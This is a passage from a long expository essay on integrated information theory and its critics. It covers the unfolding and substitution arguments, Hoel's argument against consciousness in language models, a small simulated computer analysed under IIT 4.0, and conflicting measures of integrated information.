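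When the ninth bit arrives, the chain drops the oldest bit, and its answer is wrong if that bit was a 1. A chain that handles a thousand bits needs 999 gates, while the recurrent circuit still needs one.

The same construction works for any recurrent network that runs in steps. The builder duplicates the network's units as a new layer for each step and lets each layer drive the next, so *N* units that run for *T* steps become *N* × *T* units. If we treat the brain as 10¹¹ units that update once per millisecond, a feed-forward copy for an hour-long experiment has 3.6 × 10¹⁷ units.

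The time limit slightly weakens the second premise, because a long enough test can tell any particular pair apart. But every experiment ends, and a critic can choose a copy that works for longer than the experiment runs. A mistake on the ninth bit would also be poor evidence that the chain lacked consciousness during the first eight.

Doerig and colleagues use the number of parts a network needs to explain why measures related to Φ can distinguish awake patients from unconscious ones. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and feed-forward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones for the same task. On this account, awake human brains have a high Φ because they process information efficiently, and consciousness merely happens to accompany that efficiency. This is plausible for brains, but the tollbooths show that a machine with a higher Φ does not always need fewer parts.

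They also mention feed-forward and recurrent programs that play Atari video games at a superhuman level. These programs illustrate the point less well than the parity circuits, because two programs can play equally well without making the same moves.

### Adding loops that change nothing

A builder can also raise Φ without affecting behaviour. Doerig and colleagues insert one of Aaronson's high-scoring systems between two layers of a feed-forward network, then add layers that undo its effect. The outputs stay the same, but the network now contains a part with arbitrarily high Φ. According to IIT, a different insert would change the content of the experience, so the network could report seeing a cat while it was smelling ham.

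The insert must preserve all the information it receives so that the later layers can undo its effect. Doerig and colleagues note that Vandermonde matrices are invertible. This is true of V, whose score on the 2004 recipe is ambiguous, but not of W, whose duplicated rows discard half the information. W still works as the insert if the signal occupies only the first half of its components and the others stay at 0. Under version 4.0, Mayeux's ring of XOR units would work, because each state of the ring has exactly one possible predecessor at every length his theorems cover.

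### Predictions and inferences

Kleiner and Hoel argue that recurrence is not the source of the trouble. Their version of the argument applies to any theory that predicts experience from what happens inside a system. An experiment produces a dataset *o*, which includes internal data, such as a brain scan, and report data, such as answers or button presses. The theory's prediction, pred(*o*), is the set of experiences it allows given the internal data. The experimenter's inference, inf(*o*), is the experience she attributes to the subject on the basis of the reports. The experiment contradicts the theory when

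inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

that is, when the theory does not allow the experience she infers.

A substitution replaces a system with another that gives the same reports, but the theory allows the replacement none of the experiences it allowed the original. An experimenter who infers experience from reports will infer the same experience for both systems, so her inference must contradict the theory's prediction for at least one of them. Suppose a theory predicts that the recurrent parity circuit is minimally conscious and the chain is not. Their outputs match for the first eight bits, so an experimenter who goes by those outputs must judge them alike and disagree with the theory about one of them.

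Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a substitution exists for every possible report under two conditions. The theory must not make the same prediction for every system, and the internal data and the reports must be independent, meaning that a system with different internal data could give the same reports. Neural networks and general-purpose computers both allow this independence. It follows that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

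The second option is milder than its wording suggests. According to the proof, for every report, the usual inference would be mistaken for some possible system. The inference may still be correct when a person gives the report. Someone who trusts people's reports but not those of unfolded copies can therefore choose this option without giving up any of her beliefs, although she still has to explain why she trusts one and not the other.

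A theorist could try to prevent substitutions by tying the predictions to the reports. In the extreme case, which Kleiner and Hoel call strict dependence, the reports determine the internal data that the theory uses. Anyone who knows which reports are possible then knows whether the theory will pass without running the experiment. For example, someone might claim that a parity circuit is aware of an odd count whenever it outputs 1. If the experimenter also uses the output to judge what the circuit is aware of, nothing the circuit does can count against the claim.

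Kleiner and Hoel don't think that other sciences have this problem. A physicist testing a theory that relates temperature to the motion of particles can measure the motion and check the temperature separately with a thermometer. In consciousness research, on the usual assumptions, the physical state of the brain determines both the scan and the report, and nobody has an instrument that measures the experience directly.

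### Which theories have the problem

Doerig and colleagues thought that functional theories were safe from the unfolding argument. They sketched a feed-forward global workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other processes can read them at any layer. Information is still available throughout the system, so a supporter of global workspace theory can accept the unfolded version as conscious. But a different substitute, a system that looked up each response in an enormous list, would give the same reports without broadcasting anything.

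Kleiner and Hoel therefore extend the problem to most current theories. For some of these, the side of the dilemma they face depends on how the theory is interpreted.

| Theory | What it uses to predict experience | Problem, according to Kleiner and Hoel |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Causal structure | Substitution |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals returning to earlier stages | Substitution |
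| Global workspace theory, neural version | Widespread activity in long-range connections | Substitution |
| Global workspace theory, on some readings | Information available for report | Unfalsifiable |
| Higher-order theory | Internal representations of mental states | Substitution |
| Attention schema theory | Arguably, what the system can report | Unfalsifiable |
| Behaviourism | Behaviour | Unfalsifiable |

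*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) adds an argument about theories in which consciousness depends on the program a system runs. Every function that a computer can calculate has a shortest program, and we can substitute it for any other program that calculates the same function. If the theory's prediction changes, the substitution counts against the theory. If the prediction is the same for every program that calculates the function, the program makes no difference, and the theory concerns only inputs and outputs. For example, one parity program flips a bit whenever it reads a 1, and another counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd. Both give the same answers, so those answers can't support a theory in which only one of the programs is conscious.

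Ganesh (2020), in *C-Wars*, defended functionalism against Kleiner and Hoel. As Hoel describes the objection, a functionalist's prediction should change along with the inference after a substitution, so the two always match. Hoel replies that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. This seems right if "function" means only the system's input–output behaviour. If a functionalist means something more specific, such as a particular way of processing information internally, the substitution argument applies again.

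In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a public letter that called IIT pseudoscience and cited the unfolding argument. Hoel (2023), in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, replied that the signatories' own theories would have the same problem if anyone stated them precisely enough. He no longer helps develop IIT and has published criticisms of it, so he had little reason to protect it.

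### Whose reports count

IIT's defenders mostly accept that feed-forward copies are possible but dispute the value of the copies' reports as evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. According to a blogger's summary of a draft, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they would add an exception to the premises, so that two systems with the same outputs may be indistinguishable in other respects, but not in whether they are conscious. They also think that when we compare a person with a machine of unknown design, what we know about the person's internal workings should count in her favour.

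A fairly strong reply uses ordinary reasoning by analogy. Each of us knows of one conscious system, and it has a brain full of loops. Other people resemble it in both structure and behaviour, while a feed-forward copy resembles it only in behaviour, so we have better evidence that other people are conscious. But brains also have blood vessels and a certain temperature, and analogy alone doesn't establish that loops matter more than these do.

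Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, conclude that researchers should restrict which systems they build the science on, instead of restricting its methods. Researchers can then use experiments on people to support a theory without having to treat an unfolded network's outputs as data. This restriction fits how people react to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Many people who trust their friends' reports of their experiences would not trust the same reports from Blockhead.

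Kleiner and Hoel had already objected to relying on humans alone. Under that rule, if an octopus behaved as though it were in pain and a theory predicted no pain, researchers would have to side with the theory. This is a good objection to ignoring animals entirely, but a less strict rule could give an animal's behaviour more weight the more closely the animal resembles us. Kleiner and Hoel add that the problem might also arise within human brains, since magnetic stimulation could change the internal data while the reports stay the same. But experimenters would have to find such a case, and it would be ordinary evidence against a theory rather than a refutation in advance.

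In an earlier reply, Kleiner rejected the premise that brain activity cannot serve as evidence in a test. He showed that the unfolding argument's premises would count against almost all theories, and that the argument fails without the premise he rejected. Researchers already rely on indirect signs. In some experiments, they establish that an involuntary eye movement tracks what people say they see, then use the movement instead of asking for reports. They could come to trust a brain signal in the same way. But that trust would be based on reports by people with brains, and nobody could check whether the signal's absence from an unfolded copy means that the copy experiences nothing. So this reply also gives the human case special weight.

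According to Kleiner and Hoel, Niccolò Negro has suggested that theories based on the structure of experience might be immune to part of the problem. IIT claims to start from features that every experience has, so its supporters can say that those features give it some support. Kleiner and Hoel answer that testing would be unnecessary only if those features singled out one theory, but IIT's axioms seem compatible with more than one set of mathematical postulates.

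Albantakis replies that a person, unlike a feed-forward copy, can check her reports against her own experience. On this view, a report is useful because it passes on something the speaker already knows, and the copy has nothing to pass on. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees agrees with a working one whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but we can learn the room's temperature only from the working one. If Albantakis is right, the unfolding argument starts by wrongly treating reports as the basic evidence, when they are only a way of sharing it.

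However, introspection reveals only the conscious half of a comparison, as Doerig and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on criteria. Someone who fails to see a masked arrow cannot learn by introspection how her brain processed it. The woman with the hearing implant is a harder case because, according to IIT, her experience of sound has changed, but the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. She therefore compares, remembers and reasons as before, and sincerely says that she has checked and found no difference. If introspection can fail without her being able to notice, it is a weaker foundation than Albantakis needs.

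### The reply of 2022

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that the appeal to experience counts against IIT. Because IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, they say, it implies that consciousness has no effects and that we cannot trust people's reports of their experience. But IIT's axioms depend on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory loses the reason for accepting it.

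The claim that consciousness would have no effects under IIT seems too strong. IIT identifies an experience with a causal structure, and in a human brain that structure helps to produce the person's report of the experience. This remains true even if a different structure could have produced the same words, just as a match can start a fire that lightning could also have started.

The point about trust is harder to answer. A feed-forward copy of Tononi would write the same axioms and insist that they were self-evident. Tononi can reply that he relies on his experience, not his reports of it, and that readers can check the axioms against their own experience. But introspection can at most confirm that experience is unified, and neither introspection nor reports can test whether that unity requires feedback loops.

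### Language models and continual learning

In the December 2025 paper, Hoel applies substitution to large language models, programs trained on text that generate answers to whatever a user writes. He considers a basic model in use, whose internal connections no longer change. A feed-forward network with a single layer between input and output can approximate the model's answers as closely as one likes, and a lookup table can then reproduce that network. A circuit of seven XOR gates that calculates the parity of eight bits can be replaced in a similar way, first by 128 AND gates, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s, that feed a single OR gate, and then by a table with 256 rows.

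Hoel compares a language model with a lookup table that gives identical answers. He argues that a theory could classify the table as conscious only because of its answers, since nothing else about it could support that prediction, and that such a theory would be unfalsifiable. If a theory classifies the model as conscious but not the table, their identical answers are evidence against the theory. Hoel concludes that no testable theory could classify the model as conscious, and that the model therefore isn't conscious.

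This last step also assumes, as Hoel states, that some testable theory of consciousness is true. Otherwise, the models might be conscious even though no testable theory could imply it. Like the unfolding argument, this argument treats outputs as the only evidence. IIT's defenders reject that premise but can accept the conclusion because, as Hoel notes, such models are feed-forward and have no integrated information.

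The same argument seems to apply to people, since a large enough table could list a person's responses to everything that might happen in an hour. Hoel's main answer is that people learn continually. He builds on work by O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, who showed that a fixed feed-forward network cannot replace every recurrent network whose connections change with experience. Schurger also helped write the original unfolding argument. A language model seems to remember a conversation because the program feeds it the whole conversation again with each new message. Similarly, a parity circuit without memory would need all the earlier bits again each time, while a circuit with a memory bit needs only the new one.

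The parity circuits also show that Hoel's definition of a static system does not separate learning from simple memory. He calls a system static if earlier inputs cannot make it respond differently to the same input later. The XOR gate with its memory bit is not static, because the first 1 changes its output from 0 to 1 and the second changes it back. The feed-forward chain isn't static either, since its output depends on the latest eight bits. Hoel says that continual learning is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so he needn't accept that either circuit is conscious. However, he acknowledges that he has not ruled out substitutes that learn.

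Hoel also has to show that a theory based on learning would be falsifiable. He considers two systems that currently behave alike, although learning has changed them differently inside. The theory makes different predictions about the two systems even though their reports agree, and he criticises other theories for this kind of mismatch. He can accept it here because he counts only widespread mismatches as a refutation, and because later behaviour may reveal what each system has learned. But a defender of recurrence can point out that later behaviour also reveals the difference between the parity circuit and any particular chain. If Hoel replies that a critic can always build a longer chain, he needs to show that nobody can do the same for a system that learns.

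## A small computer that simulates a smaller network

Unlike a feed-forward copy, a programmable computer can imitate a recurrent network for as long as it has power. It stores the network's present state, looks up the next one and stores that instead. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues designed a very small computer of this kind and analysed it with IIT. They conclude that, if IIT is right, a computer could simulate everything we do, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without having our experience.

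### How the computer works

The computer simulates a network called the target, which has four two-state units, P, Q, R and S. The units influence one another in loops and follow a fixed rule with no randomness. Four units have 16 joint states, so a table of 16 four-bit rows, 64 bits in all, completely describes the target's behaviour.

The computer has 117 two-state units. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) liken it to a von Neumann machine, the standard design in which a processor runs a program held in memory. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the target network's present state, and other registers hold the network's table as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of several stored values, uses the present state to select the right row. Buffer units hold the result until a clock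 lets the data registers copy it.

Suppose the data registers hold 1010 and the row for that state is 0111 (a made-up row). The multiplexer passes on 0111, the buffers hold it, and at the right tick the data registers change from 1010 to 0111. One step of the target takes the computer eight updates, and the data registers stay the same in between. If we read them at every eighth update, we see the target's sequence of states for as long as the computer runs.

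A programmer only has to change the table to simulate a different network. A 64-bit table can describe any of the 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) deterministic four-unit networks.

Unlike the parity chain and the one-way tollbooth, the computer contains feedback, because the state travels from the data registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back to the registers.

### One complex or twenty-four

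Under version 4.0 of IIT, the target forms a single complex, or conscious system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess AI consciousness, gives the target's Φ as 391.25 ibits. Version 4.0 uses ibits, or intrinsic bits, which weight the information in a transition by the transition's probability. The computer as a whole has zero system integrated information (φₛ) and breaks up into 24 small complexes.

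| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | At most 6 ibits in each complex |

The target's Φ is high only for a network of its size. Chandaria and colleagues show a six-unit lattice with a Φ of 11,452 ibits and a mostly feed-forward six-unit network with a Φ of 0.48. Still, every complex in the computer has less than 2 percent of the target's Φ. IIT doesn't allow adding up the Φ of separate complexes, but even the sum could not exceed 144 ibits.

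A whole computer can score zero because of its clock. In an ordinary design, the clock drives the registers and nothing drives the clock, so any set that includes both scores zero, like the pair of bits in which B copies A. Without the clock, the set still scores low because the other parts interact through what Marshall and colleagues call bottlenecks, shared components that most of the influence has to pass through. Cutting the machine at a bottleneck loses little, so small, tightly connected groups score higher than any large one.

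Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the computer's states and for a second target, a four-unit network that follows Rule 110. Under this rule, each unit's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The two targets have very different causal structures, but the computer's complexes stay small and simple whichever one it simulates. The choice of Rule 110 matters because a long enough row of such units can, in principle, carry out any computation.

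From this, Marshall and colleagues infer that standard digital computers "do not give rise to consciousness". Under IIT, that is slightly too strong, because each of the 24 complexes has a small Φ and so should have a minimal experience, like the photodiode with a detector and a predictor. IIT implies only that the computer does not have one experience as a whole and that no part of it has the target's experience.

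### Coarser descriptions

Someone might object that single logic units are the wrong level for describing a computer. IIT's developers have to take this objection seriously because their own paper, *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018), found that some simple systems have a higher Φ at a coarser level than at the finest one. IIT 4.0 therefore requires using whichever level gives the highest φₛ. A coarse unit, called a macro unit, can combine many small units and take several updates to change state.

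The obvious choice for the computer is four macro units, one built around each data register, that change state once every eight updates. At this level, the computer has the same table as the target and responds to interference in the same way. If an experimenter flips P′ at the start of a cycle, the multiplexer selects the row for the altered state, and the registers then reach the state the target would have reached after the same change. If IIT's rules allowed these four macro units, with everything else treated as a fixed background, the computer would have the target's Φ of 391.25.

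IIT does not accept them as macro units, because it requires a macro unit to be irreducible itself. Marshall and colleagues explain that, without this rule, one could build an irreducible whole from reducible parts. The computer's multiplexer, program and clock help update all four registers, including P′, so the machinery cannot be divided into a separate set for each register. They say that the units IIT does recognise do not match the computer's function, and that the bottlenecks remain at coarser levels.

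An exhaustive check is impossible because the 117 units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, even before anyone groups them into larger units or uses longer time steps. The claim about coarser levels therefore has to rest on general features of the design. Bottlenecks help here too, because they allow shortcuts in the calculation.

The rule that macro units must themselves be irreducible is also open to dispute. Wholes often have properties that their parts lack, such as a magnet's critical temperature, which none of its atoms has. IIT's developers can answer that irreducibility is what makes something exist as one thing, so the units must have it too. That is a good answer for someone who already accepts their argument from the unity of experience, but a functionalist who doesn't accept it has no other reason to rule out the four macro units. Without the rule, the computer and the target could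 get the same score.

### Larger computers and other designs

Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer could grow to any size and simulate ever more complicated systems while remaining just as fragmented. Complete tables would soon become too large to store, because a table for *n* units takes *n* × 2ⁿ bits, which is 64 bits for four units but about 21 million for twenty. To simulate a brain, a computer would have to calculate each neuron's next state from a rule instead. This would require a different program, but an ordinary computer would still run it with a clock, a memory and shared processing circuits.

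The extrapolation is reasonable, though nobody has calculated φₛ for a commercial processor. Modern chips have many cores that work in parallel, and the largest complex in such a chip could have a Φ well above 6. Φ can rise steeply with size, as it does in Mayeux's ring of XOR units.

That ring also shows that digital electronics can form a high-Φ complex, so whether a computer contains one depends on its design. An engineer could add such a ring to a computer's chip, connected to nothing else, and the computer would then contain a complex with an enormous Φ while running its programs as before. They could also build the target itself from four logic units on a chip.

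The claim that simulation doesn't reproduce causal structure is better supported, because the added ring would have the same structure whether the computer was simulating the target, a brain or the weather. To give a machine the target's structure, an engineer has to arrange physical parts so that they influence one another as P, Q, R and S do, but loading a program into a conventional computer doesn't rearrange its parts.

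### Why functionalists object

The computer does everything the target network does, but according to IIT it lacks the target's consciousness. Functionalists find this as odd as IIT's claim that a grid that does nothing is conscious.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argues against IIT with a neuron-replacement thought experiment in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In such arguments, an engineer replaces a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals just as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

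We can adapt the argument to the toy computer. An engineer replaces P with a tiny computer that receives the same signals and sends the same replies, then does the same for Q, R and S, leaving the connections among the four in place. The engineer then lets the four devices share a clock, then a program memory, then a multiplexer, until the result is much like the 117-unit machine. The system's behaviour stays the same throughout, apart from its speed. According to IIT, the original complex must disappear at some point. This could happen at the first replacement, if the tiny computer isn't an irreducible whole and so can't count as a unit.

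IIT's defenders can correctly reply that every step changes something physical, and that anyone with enough computing power could work out which step destroys the complex. But the case is still strange for a person, because she would lose her experience, all at once or in stages, and never say that anything had changed. The hearing implant raises the same difficulty for one sense.

Chandaria and colleagues offer functionalists an easier response. They point out that the target and the computer have the same input–output behaviour but different algorithms. In the target, P, Q, R and S act on one another directly, while the computer fetches rows from a stored table. Computational functionalists think consciousness depends on the algorithm, so they can agree with IIT that the two machines differ.

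This is a fair criticism of Findlay and colleagues, who say their result contrasts sharply with computational functionalism. But the disagreement remains. The four data registers respond to every change of state as the target's units do, and some functionalists think that is enough for two systems to have the same organisation. A program that calculated a brain's activity neuron by neuron would follow the brain's organisation even more closely, and IIT would imply the same conclusion about the computer running it.

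Some functionalists think consciousness requires more than matching behaviour but do not rule out conscious computers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a standard that separates recurrent systems from lookup tables and unfolded copies. Whether a stored-program computer meets this standard depends on how both its hardware and the virtual system running on it are organised, whereas under IIT only the hardware matters.

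### Simulating a causal structure and having one

According to IIT, simulating a causal structure does not create it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, explains that causal power in IIT depends on a system's physical connections, not on what the system simulates. Koch takes the same view of whole brains. According to Penguin's summary of his 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, even a perfect software model of the brain has only "fake consciousness".

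A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, and people often use this comparison to illustrate how a computer could simulate a conscious system without being conscious. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so the comparison helps only if consciousness is more like wetness than like addition, which is what the two sides disagree about.

IIT's developers don't need the comparison, because the theory identifies an experience with a cause–effect structure. The toy computer shows that a simulation can lack the structure of what it simulates. If IIT is right that the structure is the experience, the simulation lacks the experience too, but the calculation can't support that premise. Albantakis expects the dispute to depend on which theory better explains human experience, however sophisticated AI becomes. Settling it may take a long time, because a human brain has both the algorithm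 and the wiring, so most evidence from people fits either view.

She also explains why we might wrongly expect intelligence and consciousness to go together in computers. When researchers evolved simple simulated agents with small neural networks, the agents' integrated information (Φ) rose over the generations if they faced complex enough environments under biological constraints. If animals evolved in a similar way, clever animals would tend to have a high Φ. Engineers don't design computers under those constraints, so we could infer little about a computer's Φ from its abilities.

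### Neuromorphic hardware

Chandaria and colleagues explain that, according to IIT, two systems with the same cause–effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. The most promising alternative to a conventional computer is neuromorphic hardware, electronics that imitate the organisation of nervous systems. Many neuron-like elements work in parallel, exchange brief signals and adjust their own connections, instead of sending everything through a central processor. In the talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch said that human-level consciousness in a machine would require this kind of architecture.

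Marshall and colleagues propose programming a neuromorphic machine to reproduce a small target and then comparing the two causal structures. They mention BrainScaleS, a system in which electronic circuits act as physical neurons. The machine might have little integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches it. Only a match would suggest that the machine had an experience like the target's. According to IIT, a machine with a rich but unrelated structure would also be conscious, but its experience would differ from the target's.

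This was still a research proposal in late 2025. One obstacle is that neuromorphic machines lack the bottlenecks that made the 117-unit computer manageable, so the machines that IIT's developers consider the best candidates are also the hardest to score. Marshall and colleagues plan to develop approximations and check them against exact calculations for small networks.

A computer described as "neuromorphic" does not necessarily have a high Φ, either. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine developed at the University of Manchester, runs its neurons as software on ordinary processor cores, many to a core. Each core is organised much like the toy computer, so IIT's reasons for expecting a low Φ apply to it as well.

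Marshall and colleagues also want to add randomness to both the target and the machine. They now hold that a system needs some indeterminism to have alternative states of its own, which IIT requires for causal power. The original target follows its table without randomness, so its Φ might no longer be 391.25 under this change to the theory. The computer would still be fragmented, but the network it simulates might no longer count as conscious either.

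## Small networks on which rival measures disagree

Findlay and colleagues could compare the toy computer with its target because version 4.0 of IIT gave each a definite score. But Φ is only one of many formulas for integrated information. Critics have found small systems on which the formulas give conflicting results, and others on which a single formula gives more than one result.

### Two bits that are always equal

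Suppose two bits each copy their own present state, so neither affects the other. Suppose also that they are always equal, and that 00 and 11 are equally likely. The state of the pair carries 1 bit of information about its previous state, because it tells us which of the two that was. Either bit alone tells us the same thing, so each part also carries 1 bit. An obvious way to measure integration is to take the information in the whole and subtract the sum of the information in the parts, which gives

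1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

If all four states are equally likely instead, the pair carries 2 bits about its past and each part still carries 1. Whole minus sum is then 0, as it should be for two bits that don't interact. The two cases have the same wiring and differ only in the assumed probabilities.

The score goes negative because the formula subtracts the shared information twice. *Measuring Integrated Information* suggests reading it as the information that only the whole provides minus the information that the parts duplicate. This explains −1 as a statistic, but it is unclear what a negative amount of consciousness would be.

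A rival formula, stochastic interaction, measures how much more uncertain we are about the system's past when we look at each part separately than as a whole. When all states are equally likely, the two formulas give the same value, which is the version 2.0 measure averaged over the system's states. Otherwise, stochastic interaction is higher by the amount of information the parts share at any one moment.

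| Update rule | States that occur | Whole | Parts | Whole minus sum | Stochastic interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit copies itself | All four | 2 bits | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each bit copies itself | 00 and 11 | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each bit copies the other | All four | 2 bits | 0 + 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each bit copies the other | 00 and 11 | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both copy a fresh coin toss | 00 and 11 | 0 bits | 0 + 0 | 0 | 1 |

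Stochastic interaction is never negative, but it fails on the last system. It is 1 bit there, even though the system's two bits share a common cause and no information passes between them.

When only 00 and 11 occur, both formulas also give the same score to bits that copy themselves and bits that copy each other. No formula could distinguish the two machines from observation alone, because they produce identical records. The official versions of IIT avoid this problem by treating all states as equally likely, regardless of how often each occurs. A theorist can do that for a circuit on paper, but researchers studying a brain have to use the frequencies they record. *Measuring Integrated Information* notes that the result then measures the system's dynamics rather than its mechanism.

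### Six measures on simulated networks

*Measuring Integrated Information* compares six measures that work with recorded frequencies. The test networks have two or eight units, each holding a number instead of a bit. A unit's next value is a weighted sum of the present values of the units connected to it, plus random noise. The experimenters can vary the strength of the connections and how much noise the units share. A good measure should rise as the connections get stronger and fall as the units share more noise, since shared noise makes units alike without any influence between them.

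To compare the formulas fairly, the experimenters split each network only into halves of equal size and searched for the split with the weakest link between the halves. This avoided normalisation, which was one source of trouble in Aaronson's systems.

| Measure | What it measures | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minus sum | Information about the past lost by splitting the system | Erratic, and negative when units are strongly correlated |
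| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty about the past gained by splitting it | Mostly follows shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information that the parts provide only in combination | Responds to both as it should |
| Decoder-based | Loss of accuracy in decoding the past when one ignores links between parts | Responds to both as it should |
| Geometric | Distance from the closest model with the connections cut | Mostly follows connection strength |
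| Causal density | Average flow of information from one unit to another | Responds to both as it should |

In the two-unit network, each unit's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise. We calculate that the pair always carries 0.74 bits about its previous state, however much noise the units share. With independent noise, each unit alone carries 0.31 bits about its own previous state, so whole minus sum is about 0.12. This score falls to zero when the correlation between the noises is only about 0.15. As the correlation approaches 1, the units become nearly identical, like the two equal bits, and the score approaches −0.74, while stochastic interaction grows without limit.

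The experimenters then ranked six ways of wiring eight units. A one-way ring ranked first on four measures and second on the other two. The fully connected network ranked last on all six because its units are so strongly correlated. But the one-way ring ranked last on network theorists' own index of complexity, which is high when a network combines tight local clusters with short paths between distant units. The ranking also depends on the overall strength of the connections. Two of the networks, found in an earlier search for wirings with a high whole-minus-sum score, rank first on that measure only when the connections are weaker.

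The three measures that passed the noise test rank the six networks in three different orders, so researchers can't treat these measures as interchangeable. A correlation between one of them and wakefulness would give little support to another. Passing the test means only that a measure reflects a balance between integration and independence, which is a theoretical ideal and not an observation about consciousness. All the simulated networks were linear, so the same measures might behave differently on logic gates.

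### Hundreds of possible formulas

There are many more than six candidate measures. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classifies formulas by how they approximate the system as two parts that don't affect each other (5 options), which probability distributions they compare (12 options), and how they measure the difference (7 options). This gives 420 combinations.

Tegmark then requires a measure to have some minimal properties, such as never being negative and being zero when the parts are independent. He reports that only a handful of formulas meet these requirements. Of the fifteen he tabulates, whole minus sum is the only one that can be negative. It can also give independent parts a nonzero score, as it does for the two equal bits. Another formula gives zero to every system without randomness, so it would give zero to every logic circuit in this debate, including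 the XOR grid and the tollbooths.

Other requirements are more contentious, such as the requirement that a measure always give zero when influence runs in only one direction. Only four of the fifteen measures meet it, and all four are the version 3.0 measure or close relatives of it. Theorists who adopt this requirement must assign zero integration to feed-forward systems, a result that critics of IIT challenge with the unfolding argument and that defenders dispute with them. Theorists can avoid that result by dropping the requirement, but the mathematics of integration doesn't settle whether they should.

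The classification also doesn't cover integrated synergy, which did well in the simulations. Defining integrated synergy requires a measure of duplicated information, and theorists have not agreed on one. Tegmark limits his conclusions to integration and allows that consciousness may require more.

### Physical systems without a definite Φ

A theory that identifies consciousness with one quantity must do more than narrow the candidate formulas to a short list. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that the theory's axioms should permit only one formula, which should give an answer for every physical system. They find that version 3.0 of integrated information theory falls short in three ways.

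One problem with version 3.0 is that it needs a distance between states. It compares probability distributions using the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For bits, the distance between two states is the number of bits that differ. But if each of two units can hold a number, the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) could be 7 (adding the changes along each axis), 5 (in a straight line) or 4 (the largest single change). Barrett and Mediano see nothing in the axioms that favours one of these. Version 4.0 avoids this particular problem because it measures how strongly a system specifies one state, which doesn't require distances between states.

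Barrett and colleagues say the other two problems remain. The theory treats all states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity without definite limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. A theorist can divide the voltage into steps, but then has to show that Φ doesn't grow without limit as the steps get finer. Pruss's hard drives are an example of the danger under the older formula, because their score has no upper limit.

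The formulas also require the next state to depend only on the present one. Barrett and Mediano show how this requirement can fail with a random walk, in which a coin toss moves a walker one place up or down at every step. Suppose we describe the walker with a single bit, which is 1 when the walker is above a certain threshold. To calculate Φ, we need the probability that a 1 is followed by another 1. If the walker is just above the threshold, the probability is 1/2, and if it is any higher, the bit is certain to stay at 1. The overall probability therefore depends on where the walker is likely to be, but the places on an endless line can't all be equally likely.

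If we allow only the ten places nearest the threshold, the probability is 0.95, and with a hundred places it is 0.995. Taking the limit doesn't help, because it gives a bit that never changes, while the real bit changes repeatedly.

Tegmark points out that a system with a finite memory becomes memoryless if we include enough past states in the description of its present. This works for many machines, such as a circuit with a two-step delay, but not for the walker's bit, because no fixed number of past bits is enough to determine how far the walker is from the threshold. We could describe the walker by its position instead, but IIT requires a search over every description of a system. Barrett and Mediano therefore argue that even one description without a definite score leaves the maximum undefined.

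IIT's developers could restrict the search to memoryless descriptions. They would need a reason beyond mathematical convenience, and the restriction would exclude many descriptions that neuroscientists use, since brain activity has memory at levels from ion channels to scalp recordings. Barrett and Mediano suggest a more radical change, in which Φ would depend only on the structure of the system's present physical state. That would reverse one of IIT's best-known commitments, because two machines in exactly the same physical state would have to get the same score even if they would respond differently to interference.

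Φ can still be calculated for an idealised logic circuit, which has finitely many states and no memory beyond its present state, but ties can prevent a unique answer.

### Ties in a circuit of two gates

The ties in Aaronson's Vandermonde system were between partitions, but *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) points out that version 3.0 also has ties between possible causes of a system's state. Hanson and Walker pursued this problem in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023), which introduces an algorithm that lists every value of Φ the definition allows for a system. They had earlier counted 83 values for a system of one AND gate and one OR gate.

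Such ties arise, for example, when an AND gate and an OR gate each take both gates as inputs and both are at 0. Version 3.0 requires finding the part of the system's past that each gate's state constrains most. If the AND gate is at 0, the two gates can't both have been at 1 one step earlier. The remaining possibilities are 00, 01 and 10, so the probability that the AND gate was at 0 is 2/3, which is 1/6 higher than the 1/2 it would be without this information. By symmetry, the same is true of the OR gate's past.

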